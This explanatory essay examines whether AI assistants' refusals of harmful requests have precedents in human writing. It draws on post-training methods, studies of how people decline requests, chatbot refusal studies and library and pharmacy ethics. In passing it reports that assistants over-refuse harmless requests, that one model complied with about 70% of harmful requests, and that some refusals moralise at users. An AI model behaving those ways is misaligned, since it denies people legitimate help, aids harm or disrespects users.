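# Whether AI assistants' refusals have a natural precedent in human-written text

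## What an assistant's refusal is and what would count as a precedent

An AI assistant is a program that answers requests typed in ordinary language. It is built on a language model, a statistical system that predicts text. Well-known assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all decline some requests. They will usually refuse to help someone empty a stranger's bank account, for example, and often give a reason. Developers intend these refusals. Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic stated this aim early, writing in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) that an assistant asked to aid in a dangerous act "should politely refuse".

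People also decline to help with harm, and language models learn from text that people wrote. A model could therefore learn to refuse from existing writing if refusals appear in it often and clearly enough. A natural precedent is text that people wrote for purposes other than training AI, in which someone declines a harmful request. Developers could collect such text if it is plentiful, but if it is scarce they have to write refusals themselves or have a model generate them.

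### How developers make an assistant

Developers start with pretraining, in which they repeatedly adjust the model to assign a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in a very large body of text. A token is a word or a piece of one. Askell and colleagues trained their models on 400 billion tokens, mostly filtered web pages and books from the internet.

The result is a base model, which continues text and has no settled habit of answering. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, because web pages contain both. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave the base version of Google's Gemma 2 9B instructions in the format used by its chat version. The model mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense.

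Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The training data is mostly pairs of requests and answers. Human annotators or language models usually write these pairs, according to *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024).

A demonstration is a request paired with an answer for the assistant to imitate. In an invented example, the request is "Write a text that looks like it comes from my neighbour's bank, so she sends me her PIN", and the answer is "I won't write that, because its purpose is to steal from her. If you think scammers are after her, I can help you write her a warning." Training on this demonstration makes the assistant more likely to produce those words after that request. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, with the answer as the text to predict.

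A preference pair consists of two answers to one request and a label showing which is better. In another invented example, a man asks how to read his girlfriend's messages without her noticing. Answer A starts to list ways of doing it. Answer B declines because she has not agreed to it, and offers to help him plan a conversation about whatever is worrying him. B is labelled as better. Developers can use many such pairs to train a separate scoring model, whose scores are then used to adjust the assistant, or they can train the assistant on the pairs directly. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a procedure in which crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked the more helpful of two replies at every turn, or the more harmful one when their task was to provoke bad behaviour. The model wrote both replies, so the crowdworkers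 contributed only the request and the choice.

Some preference data come from existing websites. *Safer-Instruct* (2023) mentions datasets that use votes on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, to mark which answers people preferred. Askell and colleagues ran a preliminary round of preference training on data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and reverted Wikipedia vandalism. Votes can rank a refusal only if somebody posted it. *Safer-Instruct* treats safety preference data as a separate group that researchers build for the purpose, and one of its examples combines prompts from an adversarial testing set with replies from a language model.

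A post-trained model can also comply with most harmful requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that one such model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, complied with about 70% of the requests in a benchmark of harmful requests. The reason is unclear because the model's developer has not disclosed the training data.

### Which replies count as refusals

In the search for precedents, a refusal is a reply that does not deliver what was requested because the speaker will not, rather than cannot, do so. Researchers often use the word more broadly. Von Recum and colleagues count any reply in which a model partly or wholly declines an instruction, and sort these replies into "should not" and "cannot". The "should not" group covers illegality, privacy, hazardous information, sexual or violent content, and prohibitions set by a developer. The "cannot" group covers inability, as when a text-only model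 is asked for a picture, and ignorance, as when a model has no information about last week's election.

The two groups overlap. A text-only model asked for a gory image has both kinds of grounds for refusing, and von Recum and colleagues gave up on mutually exclusive categories for this reason. The search for precedents still needs the distinction, because human writing contains many versions of "I don't know" and "I can't". If those counted as precedents, the question could be answered without considering harmful requests at all.

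It also affects measurement. Kissane and colleagues scored refusals by checking whether a reply opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". A reply that claims not to understand the request, or not to be able to fulfil it, can open the same way and be counted as a refusal. They call this an "incompetent refusal", and they saw it when they artificially pushed an older base model towards declining.

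A model's internal processing may still have something in common when it will not answer and when it cannot. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared the internal representations of these two kinds of refusal on matched prompts and concluded that they share a general commitment to decline, which the model then specifies by type. If the result holds beyond the controlled, single-turn prompts used in the comparison, ordinary statements of "I don't know" in human text could help a model learn how to decline, but not which requests to decline on principle.

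Silence is harder to classify. A person who reads a request and walks away has withheld help but produced no text. The nearest machine equivalent is a filter that blocks the request before the model replies. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, and filters blocked 2% of these requests. They describe a block as "in some ways a maximally bare refusal" but exclude blocks from their analysis because the model itself produced no text.

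Safe completion is a more recent alternative to outright refusal. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* explains that the company used to train models to comply fully or refuse, depending on how harmful the prompt looked. GPT-5's training instead assesses the answer. It penalises answers that break the safety policy, more heavily for worse breaches, and rewards safe answers for being helpful. The paper's example is a technical question about igniting fireworks, which might come from a licensed display crew or from someone building a bomb. An older model trained to comply or refuse treated the question as benign and answered it in full. GPT-5 withheld the specifications, pointed to manufacturers' data and licensed professionals, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for the supplier.

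That answer contains a refusal, so the two categories overlap. Li and colleagues therefore classify replies by whether they contain the requested output, since models sometimes state a refusal and then produce the material anyway. By that test, 77% of the replies were non-compliant and 4% partly compliant, and 39% of the non-compliant replies also provided some safer help. A pharmacist who will not sell a drug but explains where to get treatment does much the same.

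### The dispute

People disagree about how much of this behaviour human text contains. One side says that human text is full of refusals to help with harm, such as a clerk in a novel who won't forge a signature, a professional code, or a forum regular who tells a poster to drop the idea. In the discussion under the post by Kissane and colleagues, one reader was not surprised that base models decline harmful instructions, because it is "quite common for assistants to refuse instructions". Another agreed, and added that a base model would probably predict fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an "assistant". The other side says that human text rarely contains a harmful request followed by a reasoned refusal from the person asked, which is the particular sequence an assistant needs. A commenter in the same discussion could find no examples in the Pile, a collection of text used for pretraining,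 and found it hard to imagine people writing such replies.

None of these remarks is strong evidence. The commenter does not explain how they searched the Pile, and the point about assistants is a conjecture about what a model infers from a word. Developers' statements are compatible with both views. Anthropic, in its constitution for its Claude models, expects the model's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default because the model is trained on human text, but a model could have the concept of a refusal after seeing few written ones. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines. This could reflect a shortage of natural examples, but it could equally reflect convenience.

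What counts as a precedent depends largely on whether a model needs complete examples of refusal or can combine parts, such as disapproval of fraud in one text and a conscientious helper in another. An observation by Askell and colleagues suggests that it can combine them. In 2021, they prompted models with 14 fictional conversations between a person and an AI assistant, about 4,600 words in total. None showed the assistant refusing anything dangerous, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour. ChatGPT did not exist yet, so its transcripts cannot have been the source. However, two of the researchers had written the conversations to portray a helpful AI, and that portrayal accounts for part of the behaviour.

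### Four conditions for a usable precedent

Text can serve as a ready-made demonstration of an assistant's refusal only if that kind of refusal occurs among people, someone writes it down, the request and the refusal survive together, and the grounds for the refusal fit an assistant.

People may refuse harmful requests less often than it seems, because someone planning harm will tend to ask somebody who might say yes, or search alone. A chatbot probably receives many requests that nobody would bring to a stranger at a desk. If people rarely refuse such requests, there are few refusals to record, and fiction only partly makes up for the shortage, with refusals that serve a plot.

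A refusal must be written down to be a precedent in text. A shake of the head at a counter leaves no text to train on. A later account ("he asked me to fake the invoice and I said no") records that the refusal happened but usually leaves out both people's exact words.

A request and its refusal must survive together because the model has to learn when to refuse. Von Recum and colleagues write this decision as a function r̂(S, I), where S is the developer's standing instruction and I is the user's message. The function equals 1 if a refusal should follow and 0 if not, and they note that post-training teaches it implicitly. A refusal that has lost its request shows the model a case where the function equals 1, but not the message that called for it. A request that has lost its refusal can teach the wrong response, because next-word training ties the request to whatever text comes after it,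 which may be the help requested. The model also needs to see harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, with answers, or it will learn to refuse too often, a fault researchers call over-refusal.

The grounds for refusing are the least obvious of the four. People decline because they would lose their licence, the boss is watching, or they don't like the person asking. An assistant that repeats such reasons says something false about itself. Askell and colleagues wanted a model to be honest about its own abilities, and warned early on that imitation could produce an honest-seeming facade, such as a model that implies it can book a flight. Bad grounds also generalise badly. Unlike "this would hurt her", a reason such as "my manager would fire me" gives no guidance about the next request.

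Human text offers some precedent for a refusal's rationale, the stated reason for declining. Li and colleagues sorted the models' refusals by rationale. In 70% of them, the models said the act was harmful, improper or illegal, a reason a person could also have given. The models gave no reason in another 23%, cited their own rules in 6% and claimed inability in 1%.

A model can still learn from text that fails a condition, for example that people regard fraud as wrong. But before a developer can use the text as a demonstration, someone has to invent the missing request or replace the grounds, which makes the result partly a synthetic refusal, meaning one written for training.

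### One request in four settings

A refusal can meet some of the conditions without meeting others. In an invented example, a stranger asks a librarian, a pharmacist, members of an online forum and a chatbot how to obtain a dangerous quantity of a medicine, and gets a refusal each time.

| Setting | What stays in writing | Occurs among people | Written down | Request and refusal together | Grounds fit an assistant |
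|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Librarian | Probably nothing | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Pharmacist | Perhaps a line in a private record | Yes | Barely | No | Mostly not |
| Forum | A removal notice, or a thread of mixed replies | Yes | Yes | Only if the thread stays up | Partly |
| Chatbot | A full transcript | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The librarian says quietly that she won't look that up, asks whether he is all right, and offers to sit with him until a friend arrives. Her concern would suit an assistant well, but her offer would not. Researchers have run field tests on whether real librarians decline such requests. This exchange was spoken, so the library will probably keep at most a tally of questions at the desk. If he had used the library's email service, there would be a written exchange, but in a private archive.

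A pharmacist tells a man that he cannot have the amount he asked for without a prescription and that she would like to talk to him first. She may record that she declined the sale and advised him to see a doctor, but her note only summarizes her decision, leaves out his words, and is kept in a confidential file that a developer should not collect. Her reasons also depend on her position, since she has a licence and a stock of medicine and can see the customer. An assistant that told users to come back with a prescription would imply that it could check and fill one.

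The forum looks the most promising, since everything there starts out as text, but many refusals there may leave no trace. The question goes to nobody in particular, so hundreds of readers may see it, decide not to help and scroll on. A few reply with worry or a helpline number, and someone may answer the question. If a moderator then removes the post, the request disappears and only a notice citing a rule remains. If the moderator leaves the thread up, the request and the refusals survive together, possibly along with the harmful answer. An assistant could give some of these replies, such as "Please talk to someone", but not others, such as "Read the forum rules before posting".

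Unlike the other three, the chatbot would leave a log containing the man's exact words, the reply and grounds written for an assistant. OpenAI (2025) gives self-harm instructions as an example of a harmful request in its published specification of how its models should behave, and says that certain categories of instruction call for refusal or safe completion. The log fails the first condition because no person declined anything. It is also a product of the training whose human source is in question, so it cannot be a natural precedent for that training. Transcripts like this that users post online can end up in the pretraining text of later models and be mistaken for human writing. Researchers call this contamination, and since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 it has made a base model's refusals much harder to trace to people.

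## How people say no: studies of conversation, and a comparison with chatbots

People turn down requests every day, so human text contains refusals. It is less clear how common they are, or whether how people decline a favour is relevant to how an assistant should decline to help with a crime. Linguists and sociologists have good evidence about how people refuse small favours and invitations, but little about how they refuse harmful requests.

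### How often people decline

Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues (2023), in *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale*, counted refusals in 41 hours of video of 363 relatives, friends and neighbours cooking, eating, doing housework or talking. The people filmed spoke eight languages, including English, Lao, Siwu (from Ghana) and Murrinhpatha (from northern Australia). The researchers found 1,100 moments, one every 2.3 minutes on average, when someone signalled a need for immediate help, for example by asking for a knife in the kitchen.

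People complied in 752 cases, ignored the request in 108 and declined in 90. Refusals were a little over 9% of these responses, or roughly one per half hour of video. Relatives were no more helpful than friends, and culture made little difference, although Murrinhpatha speakers ignored requests more often than average. One of the researchers has speculated that ignoring people is a way of coping with persistent demands for goods and services.

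When people declined, they nearly always spoke, and they usually gave a reason. In 63% of refusals they gave only a reason, such as "I'm busy", and left the other person to infer the "no". Another 11% combined "no" with a reason, and 7% were a bare "no". The rest included turning away and telling the other person to get their own knife. People who complied hardly ever explained why. This is a precedent for one part of an assistant's refusal, because it shows that people expect a "no" to come with a reason.

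The count includes some replies from people who were unable to help, because Rossi and colleagues put unwillingness and inability in the same category. One of their examples of a reason is "There's too little left", which may be true. The number of people who could have helped but refused is probably below 90.

Refusals also tend to come late in an exchange. Conversation analysts, who study how people take turns talking, call a refusal a "dispreferred" response. The term refers to how possible answers rank in a conversation, regardless of what the speaker privately wants. In an invented example, a colleague asks for a lift to the airport and hears, "Thursday, um, I'd love to, but I think I'm working." The speaker uses a filler and a kind word, then gives a hedged reason without ever saying "no." Félix-Brasdefer (2009), in *Dispreferred Responses in Interlanguage Pragmatics*, studied language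 learners who had to turn down a native speaker of higher status. The learners mixed direct and indirect strategies to put off the refusal, sometimes while the other person kept insisting. A demonstration normally pairs one request with one answer, so a developer would have to condense an exchange like this before using it.

### Facework and the strategies of refusal

The usual explanation for all this padding is facework. "Face" is the standing a person claims in front of others, and facework is the effort to protect one's own face and the other person's. In this theory, positive face is the wish to have one's self-image valued, and negative face is the wish to act without interference. A refusal can threaten both. A man whose neighbour won't lend him a ladder may feel less liked, and he also has to change his plans.

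Leslie Beebe, Tomoko Takahashi and Robin Uliss-Weltz published a classification of refusal strategies in 1990. *Refusal Strategies* (Salazar Campillo, Safont-Jordà and Codina-Espurz, 2009) describes it as probably the most influential in the field. The classification separates expressions that can perform a refusal from "adjuncts", which only accompany one. The first group includes direct expressions ("I refuse", "No", "I can't") and a longer list of indirect ones. *The Development of Pragmatic Competence by Japanese Learners of English* (Takahashi and Beebe) illustrates the method with someone who declines a friend's dinner invitation by saying sorry, mentioning theatre tickets and suggesting a drink later. It codes this reply as regret, then excuse, then alternative.

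The table applies some of the strategies to two invented requests, a dinner invitation and a friend's request for a fake landlord's reference.

| Strategy | Declining dinner | Declining to fake the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | "I can't." | "I won't write that." |
| Regret | "I'm so sorry." | "I'm sorry." |
| Excuse | "I'm working that night." | "I'm busy this week." |
| Alternative | "How about lunch on Sunday?" | "I'll help you write an honest letter about your income." |
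| Statement of principle | "I never go out on weeknights." | "I don't lie for people." |
| Attempt to dissuade | "You'd be cooking for hours." | "They'll ring him, and you'll lose the flat." |
| Positive opinion (adjunct) | "I'd love to." | "I'd love to." |

Most of the strategies work for both requests, but the excuse and the positive opinion work only for the dinner invitation. "I'm working that night" is a polite way to decline dinner because it implies that the speaker would otherwise come, but "I'm busy this week" implies that the speaker would fake the reference next week. A positive opinion such as "I'd love to" is worse, because it expresses eagerness to fake the reference.

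People also use excuses most often. Takahashi and Beebe asked people to respond in writing to 12 situations that called for a refusal. Across all 12, twenty Americans averaged 9.5 excuses each and only 0.3 statements of principle or philosophy. Twenty Japanese people answering in Japanese averaged 9.9 excuses and 0.9 such statements. Even the principles had little to do with harm. One respondent made it a rule to eat in moderation. When a cleaner offered to pay for a broken vase, others consoled the cleaner by saying that things with shapes eventually break.

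The situations explain much of this. They included a worker's request for a raise, the boss's party, a second piece of cake and a friend's tip about a new diet. Nobody asked for help hurting anyone, so the respondents had little reason to object on moral grounds.

Turnbull and Saxton (1997), as summarised by Salazar Campillo and colleagues, studied responses to a more alarming request. They telephoned students who had agreed to take part in psychological research and asked them to join a study of reactions to electric shock. They expected refusals and analysed 70. In 44% of these, the students said they were unable to take part ("I can't"), and in 33% they named an obstacle, such as work. Only 7% expressed unwillingness ("I don't think I want to do that kind of thing"). Some of the students surely did have to work, but it is hard to believe that more than three quarters of those who refused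 were unable to come. Many were probably unwilling but said they were unable.

This habit makes it hard to collect refusals from human text. Excluding statements of inability from a search will miss many real refusals, but including them will bring in excuses that an honest assistant should not imitate. The students were also protecting themselves rather than somebody else.

### Why linguists used questionnaires

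Much of the evidence on refusal strategies comes from a questionnaire called a discourse completion test, which describes a situation and leaves a blank for respondents to write what they would say. Takahashi and Beebe used 12 situations, made up of requests, invitations, offers and suggestions. For each type, respondents had to refuse one person of higher status, one of equal status and one of lower status. Only a refusal would fit the blank, although the questionnaire never used the word. According to *I refuse you!*, the 1990 study had the same format, with three groups of 20 people and 33 categories for coding their answers.

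Written role play makes it easy to collect many refusals and compare them across languages and social ranks. Takahashi and Beebe had 80 respondents, so 12 blanks each could yield 960 refusals, all paired with a known request. Rossi and colleagues found 90 refusals in 41 hours of video, after fieldwork on five continents. Takahashi and Beebe also had some recordings of natural speech, but only from native English speakers, and they list their reliance on written role play as a limitation.

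The drawback is that people are poor judges of how they talk. *Eliciting Refusals* (2003) reports a small comparison of recorded face-to-face conversation, spoken role play and a written questionnaire. The recordings and role play produced fairly similar refusals, but the written answers were rather different. The paper still describes a use for questionnaires, based on Beebe and Cummings's (1996) argument that they reveal which stereotyped responses people in a culture know. Turnbull (2001), in *An appraisal of pragmatic elicitation techniques for the social psychological study*, preferred experiments to role play and to both written and spoken completion tasks. Similarly, *Universals and cultural diversity in the expression of gratitude* notes that questionnaires often fail to reflect actual behaviour, and that methods for comparing recordings of informal talk across cultures are recent.

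These studies don't show that refusals are missing from human text. Linguists needed speech from particular groups of people under controlled conditions, whereas an AI developer can search billions of web pages and doesn't need to control for whether the speaker outranks the listener. But the questionnaires show that natural refusals are hard to collect in matched form, with the request attached, even when the request is as ordinary as a dinner date. Refusals of harmful requests are unlikely to be easier to collect.

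Indirect refusals are even harder to search for. Takahashi and Beebe recount that President Nixon once asked Prime Minister Sato of Japan to restrict fabric exports to the United States, and Sato replied, "Zensho shimasu." The interpreter translated this literally, as "I'll take care of it." But a Japanese politician who says this is politely refusing, and Nixon became very angry when nothing happened. A program that searches for "I can't" or "I won't" would miss this refusal.

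The linguists had too few natural refusals of the kind they needed, so they asked people to write some, much as AI developers do to train their models. If written answers to invented situations reflect what people think a refusal ought to sound like, refusals written for training may have the same bias.

### How chatbots decline

Li and colleagues extended this research to chatbots, using a classification that builds on the one from 1990. They tested 12 models but count them as 16, because they ran four both with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering. The 200 prompts cover 14 categories of harm. 132 come from SORRY-Bench, a test set for measuring refusals, and 68 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots.

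The models complied fully in 17% of the 3,200 exchanges and declined in most of the others. Llama-3.1-8B complied fully or partly with 8% of the prompts, while Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode did so with 38%. Overall, the models declined 95% of the prompts about violent crime but only 47% of those that sought specialised advice.

GPT-5.5 labelled the full set. Two of the researchers checked its work by labelling 100 replies by hand. Its rationale labels matched theirs in 72 of the 77 refusals in that sample. Its labels were also reliable for apologies, but less so for some finer categories, such as whether a reply recommended a morally better course of action.

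The models usually gave an ethical reason for declining and rarely cited rules or incapacity. They gave some reason in 77% of refusals, compared with 74% for the people Rossi and colleagues filmed. The match is probably a coincidence, given how different the requests were, but it suggests that chatbots are not unusual in how often they explain themselves. Their explanations differ in content. Someone who says "I'm busy" is citing their own circumstances, while a chatbot that says "this would be fraud" is objecting to the request itself, which Li and colleagues regard as a way of blaming the user.

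The refusals were also blunt. Of these, 90% were explicit, meaning that they contained a phrase such as "I can't help with that". Only 3% gave an explanation before refusing, and GPT-5.5 found none with a hedge such as "I don't think I can". It may have missed some, because the hand-labelled sample contained no hedges either, so the researchers could not test how well it detects them. The models softened their refusals mostly by offering help. They sometimes provided safer alternatives, and in 55% of refusals they offered to do something else.

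Takahashi and Beebe's questionnaire allows a rough comparison because it had a similar category for direct expressions. The Americans in their study used an average of 4.1 direct expressions over 12 situations, so at most about a third of their refusals were direct.

Apologies have changed fastest. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0% and 4%. GPT-4o apologised in 94% of its refusals, GPT-5 in 40% and GPT-5.3 in 4%. Many of the older apologies were formulaic. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, and most of those used the same sentence: "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Some other models don't fit this trend. Qwen3-32B still apologised in 61% of its refusals, and two Llama 3.1 models from 2024 never apologised.

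The 20 Americans averaged 3.1 expressions of regret each over 12 situations, so at most about a quarter of their refusals included one. The OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised far more than these people did, and those from early 2026 apologised far less.

Li and colleagues criticise the overall style. They suggest that the models protect their own image as moral authorities at the user's expense, and they are most worried about replies to requests that involve suicide or self-harm. These replies showed more sympathy than others, but around 40% still described the request or the intention behind it as wrong, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgmental attitude. Sympathetic replies can also imply a judgment. When a prompt asked how to paralyse someone with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined and urged the user to see a mental health professional if they had thoughts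 of harming others. Li and colleagues argue that such a reply treats the user as ill and may provoke them. They did not test how users react, which is a separate question from whether the style has a human source.

### A missing precedent or a different request

The main weakness of this comparison is that Li and colleagues did not give the same 200 prompts to people. They compared the models' replies with published literature on how people refuse everyday things such as lifts, parties and pieces of cake. A person who refuses to write malware for a stranger may have no wish to soften the refusal, unlike someone who turns down a dinner invitation but wants to stay friends and has no objection to the dinner itself.

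Human text may contain few blunt refusals like these, so developers may have had to create the style. Or people might be just as blunt if they received the same requests, and linguists have never recorded it.

Some of the evidence favours the second reading. The models' style varied with the request. They refused most explicitly, and were least likely to offer an alternative, when the prompt involved sexual or violent harm, and they apologised and sympathised most when it involved self-harm. Beebe and her colleagues' 1990 classification also includes moral refusals, under statements of principle and attempts to dissuade, such as criticism and warnings about consequences. These categories suggest that people don't only make excuses when they refuse. Salazar Campillo and colleagues consider three social variables fundamental to refusals: power, social distance and the size of the imposition.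 None of these measures whether the request is wrong, so the theory gives little idea of how people would refuse a wrongful one.

Other evidence points to the developers. GPT-4o and GPT-5.3 received the same prompts, so the requests cannot explain the difference in their apologies. People also did not stop apologizing in writing in those two years. The pretraining text may have changed somewhat between the two models, but a drop from 94% to 4% seems much more likely to come from post-training. Li and colleagues leave open whether OpenAI and Anthropic intended the change or it is a side effect of some other goal.

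Both explanations are probably right about part of the style, but neither settles whether the refusals have a precedent. Developers can evidently change the wording of a refusal within a model generation or two, so the wording is weak evidence of where the behaviour came from. A model could have learned from novels and court reports that decent people do not help with fraud, then learned in post-training to refuse without an apology. Or it could have picked up "I'm sorry, but I can't" from millions of polite emails without learning anything about which requests to decline.

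Some of the difference would remain even with perfect human data. The most common human strategy is to claim to be unable, for example because of theatre tickets or a shift on Saturday, and an assistant cannot truthfully give such excuses. Its honest reason for declining a harmful request will usually concern the request itself or the developer's rules. The chatbots in the study almost never claimed to be unable, so on this point they did better than the students on the telephone.

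A fairer test would put the same harmful requests to people. A questionnaire would be easy to run, but it would mostly show what respondents think a decent person ought to say. Recordings of people refusing such requests would be better evidence, but conversations at home are unlikely to provide them because people rarely ask for things like malware there. Strangers are more likely to make harmful requests in service encounters and other institutional talk, which Rossi and colleagues left out.

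## Professionals who withhold: codes of conduct and field tests

Librarians and pharmacists serve strangers, some of whom ask for things that could hurt someone. Both professions have put their duties in writing, so they are an obvious place to look for refusals that an AI assistant could learn from. US law requires pharmacists to turn some customers away, while librarians have a professional duty to help almost everyone. When researchers posed as suspicious patrons, librarians mostly helped them.

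### Librarians' codes

The code of ethics of the American Library Association (ALA), the main professional body for librarians in the United States, opens with a promise of "the highest level of service to all library users". Its second principle commits librarians to uphold intellectual freedom and resist censorship. A companion document, the Library Bill of Rights, sets policy for libraries as institutions. Under its articles, which *Intellectual Freedom* reprints, libraries should provide all points of view on current and historical issues, and nobody should lose the right to use a library because of their age, background or opinions.

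The ALA's code makes no exception for dangerous questions or for questions a librarian disapproves of. In his 1989 talk *Ethics and the Reference Librarian*, Bunge notes that the ALA's 1981 statement on ethics told librarians to keep personal philosophies and attitudes out of their service. On his reading, a librarian whose religion forbids birth control still has to search diligently for information when a patron asks about it.

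This commitment dates from the 1930s. Knox, in *Supporting Intellectual Freedom*, attributes its strength to the codes themselves, the ALA committees set up to defend them, and a body of research on censorship. A language model trained on what librarians write about their work would probably be exposed to many more arguments for answering than for refusing.

Codes of conduct are only weak evidence of what professionals do. M. Sandra Wood, a medical librarian, pointed out in Hauptman's collection *Ethics and the Dissemination of Information* (1991) that library associations have no power to enforce their codes. She also thought that two librarians might handle the same sensitive question differently, and that one librarian might handle it differently on another day. Researchers therefore have to test librarians with harmful requests to find out how they respond.

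### Posing as a dangerous patron

Robert Hauptman ran a field test of reference librarians as a library-school student and published the results in 1976. *Information Ethics, A Philosophical Approach* (Rootes, 2003) describes the procedure. Hauptman visited six public and seven academic libraries and tried to seem like a person of questionable character. At each library, he first made sure he was speaking to the reference librarian, then asked for information on how to make a small explosive and whether it could blow up a suburban house.

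The librarians helped Hauptman. Holt (2003), in *PATRIOT Games and Patriot Acts*, calls their assistance "relatively unquestioning (if sometimes ineffective)", and Wood reports simply that they provided the information. Neither mentions a librarian who refused on ethical grounds. Hauptman complained that the librarians had made no ethical judgement of their own.

Thirteen visits by one man are a small sample, and nobody knows how menacing he seemed. Some librarians may have taken him for a chemistry student. But the conditions favoured refusal, because he asked face to face, mentioned a house, and needed a librarian's help more than he would now that people can search the web.

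Later researchers tried other topics. Robert Dowd's 1989 test used a question about how to freebase cocaine. *Making assumptions about patrons* (2009), a library student's blog post, quotes a textbook that treats his test and Hauptman's as raising the same question, whether librarians can be neutral or should consider the social consequences of the information. The student thought that withholding the information in either case would violate the first two principles of the ALA's code. The post has no authority over the profession, but it shows how easily a newcomer can read the code as a rule against refusing.

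*Excuse me, how do I commit suicide?* (Južnič et al., 2001) tested whether public librarians in Slovenia were reluctant to provide material on suicide, necrophilia, and photographs of corpses. It concluded that the problem was the quality of the service and had little to do with ethics. In other words, when patrons did not get what they wanted, the librarian had more likely searched badly than objected on ethical grounds.

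That conclusion is hard to check, because a librarian who disapproves of a question can search half-heartedly and report finding nothing, and the patron may not be able to tell this from an honest failure. Library researchers call covert tests of reference staff "unobtrusive" and usually score them by the share of questions that staff answer correctly. Whitlatch, who studied the method in academic libraries, wanted researchers to add other measures to that score and to use test questions that represent every type of query. A score based on correct answers cannot separate a refusal from a poor search, so researchers who rely on it can mistake refusal for inability. Those who count "I cannot" in a chatbot's replies risk the opposite error of treating inability as refusal.

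### When a librarian may refuse

Hauptman's article started a long debate. He recalled in 1991 that librarians had published almost nothing on the ethics of their work before the article appeared. He held that a librarian's responsibility for the community's safety can outweigh the duty to protect a person's search for information.

Holt, writing as president of a state library association, took the other side. He conceded that the librarians couldn't know whether Hauptman was a bomber, but said he could equally have been a novelist working on a thriller. Hauptman was a researcher, so the librarians who assumed an innocent purpose were right. Holt also feared what would follow if librarians began to report suspicious readers. He cited a woman in Raleigh, North Carolina, who was visited by police some days after she used a shared computer to read "Bomb School", a newspaper investigation of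 demolitions training at a military base.

Bunge thought that Hauptman was wrong to frame the problem as a clash between professional and personal ethics. Bunge argued that librarians' purely personal convictions should never limit the service, but that their obligations to third parties, such as the family in the house, can. A professional has special duties to a client because society benefits from the arrangement, so it would make no sense for those duties to require helping with violence against members of that society.

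He then gave guidelines for weighing the two. A vague suspicion that a patron might misuse information is not enough to justify refusing, but a librarian with "reasonably clear and certain knowledge" of an illegal or injurious purpose could ethically refuse. The seriousness of the possible harm also matters. Librarians tend to accept the risk that someone will use a published directory to pester a person listed in it, for example, but would judge differently if they knew that the patron was planning violence. A librarian should also consider the harm refusing can do, since students who expect the librarian to report them to their teachers will stop asking for help. Finally, the librarian should be willing to make the same decision in every similar case.

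The US Department of Justice reached a similar standard in a report to Congress on a proposed law about bomb-making information. It concluded that, with some changes, the law could survive a free-speech challenge in most cases. The modified law would cover someone who spreads such information intending that it be used for a crime, or knowing that a particular recipient intends to use it for one. Under both standards, knowledge of a particular person's purpose matters more than the topic.

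Hauptman's own behaviour falls somewhere in the middle, because he had a bad manner and asked an alarming follow-up question but announced no plan. By Bunge's standard the librarians were probably entitled to help him, although asking why he wanted to know about a house would have helped them decide. Holt and Bunge are closer to Hauptman than the argument suggests. Even Holt wrote that anyone with concrete knowledge of an unlawful plot has to consult their conscience, so the dispute is mostly about how much a librarian must know first. Librarians still disagree about neutrality in general. *Neutrality and Its Discontents*, an essay on the ethics of the profession, mentions a debate about it at a 2018 ALA meeting.

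Library ethics does contain some definite refusals, but they concern other matters. Wood describes a hospital librarian who had supplied information to an outside attorney. The hospital's own lawyer then asked for the same material. In another case, a hospital administrator asked a librarian for everything that an attorney suing the hospital had requested. Wood advises librarians to refuse requests that would violate another client's confidentiality. This is a good precedent for an assistant in most respects, because the request is specific, the librarian is able to fulfil it, and the reason for refusing is someone else's privacy. An assistant with access to several people's files could face almost the same request and decline for the same reason. But Wood does not record what anyone said, so a developer would have to write the dialogue.

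Librarians also decline to give medical and legal advice. They will find a patron the right book on a drug or a statute, but they should not interpret it or recommend a course of action. Bunge bases this rule on competence, because librarians have not trained as doctors or lawyers. He adds that they should be candid about the limits of their help and that the patron may be well advised to consult a professional. The familiar chatbot advice to see a doctor therefore has a human source, or at least a human parallel. The librarians' rule is a weaker precedent for refusing harmful requests, because they decline mainly for lack of qualifications, which is closer to being unable to help than to being unwilling.

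On suicide, the library literature conflicts with what AI developers want. Wood considers a distraught patron who asks a medical librarian for information on suicide. She thinks the librarian should probably provide it, and should consider contacting the hospital's social service department if the circumstances warrant it. A model that imitated Wood's librarian would break OpenAI's rule against self-harm instructions, and it could not send a social worker to help the person.

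### Pharmacists

Pharmacists in the United States have a legal duty to refuse invalid prescriptions for controlled substances. A federal regulation, 21 CFR 1306.04, requires each of these prescriptions to serve a legitimate medical purpose and to come from a practitioner acting in the usual course of professional practice. The prescriber is responsible for this, but the regulation gives the pharmacist who fills the prescription "a corresponding responsibility." A pharmacist who knowingly fills an invalid prescription is liable to penalties, as is the person who wrote it.

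A signed prescription is therefore not enough by itself. Suppose a man brings in a prescription for a large quantity of a strong opioid. He has driven three hours, wants to pay in cash, and is the fifth customer that day with an identical prescription from the same clinic. To prevent misuse, the law requires the pharmacist to resolve those warning signs before dispensing, for instance by phoning the clinic, and to decline if the answers are unsatisfactory.

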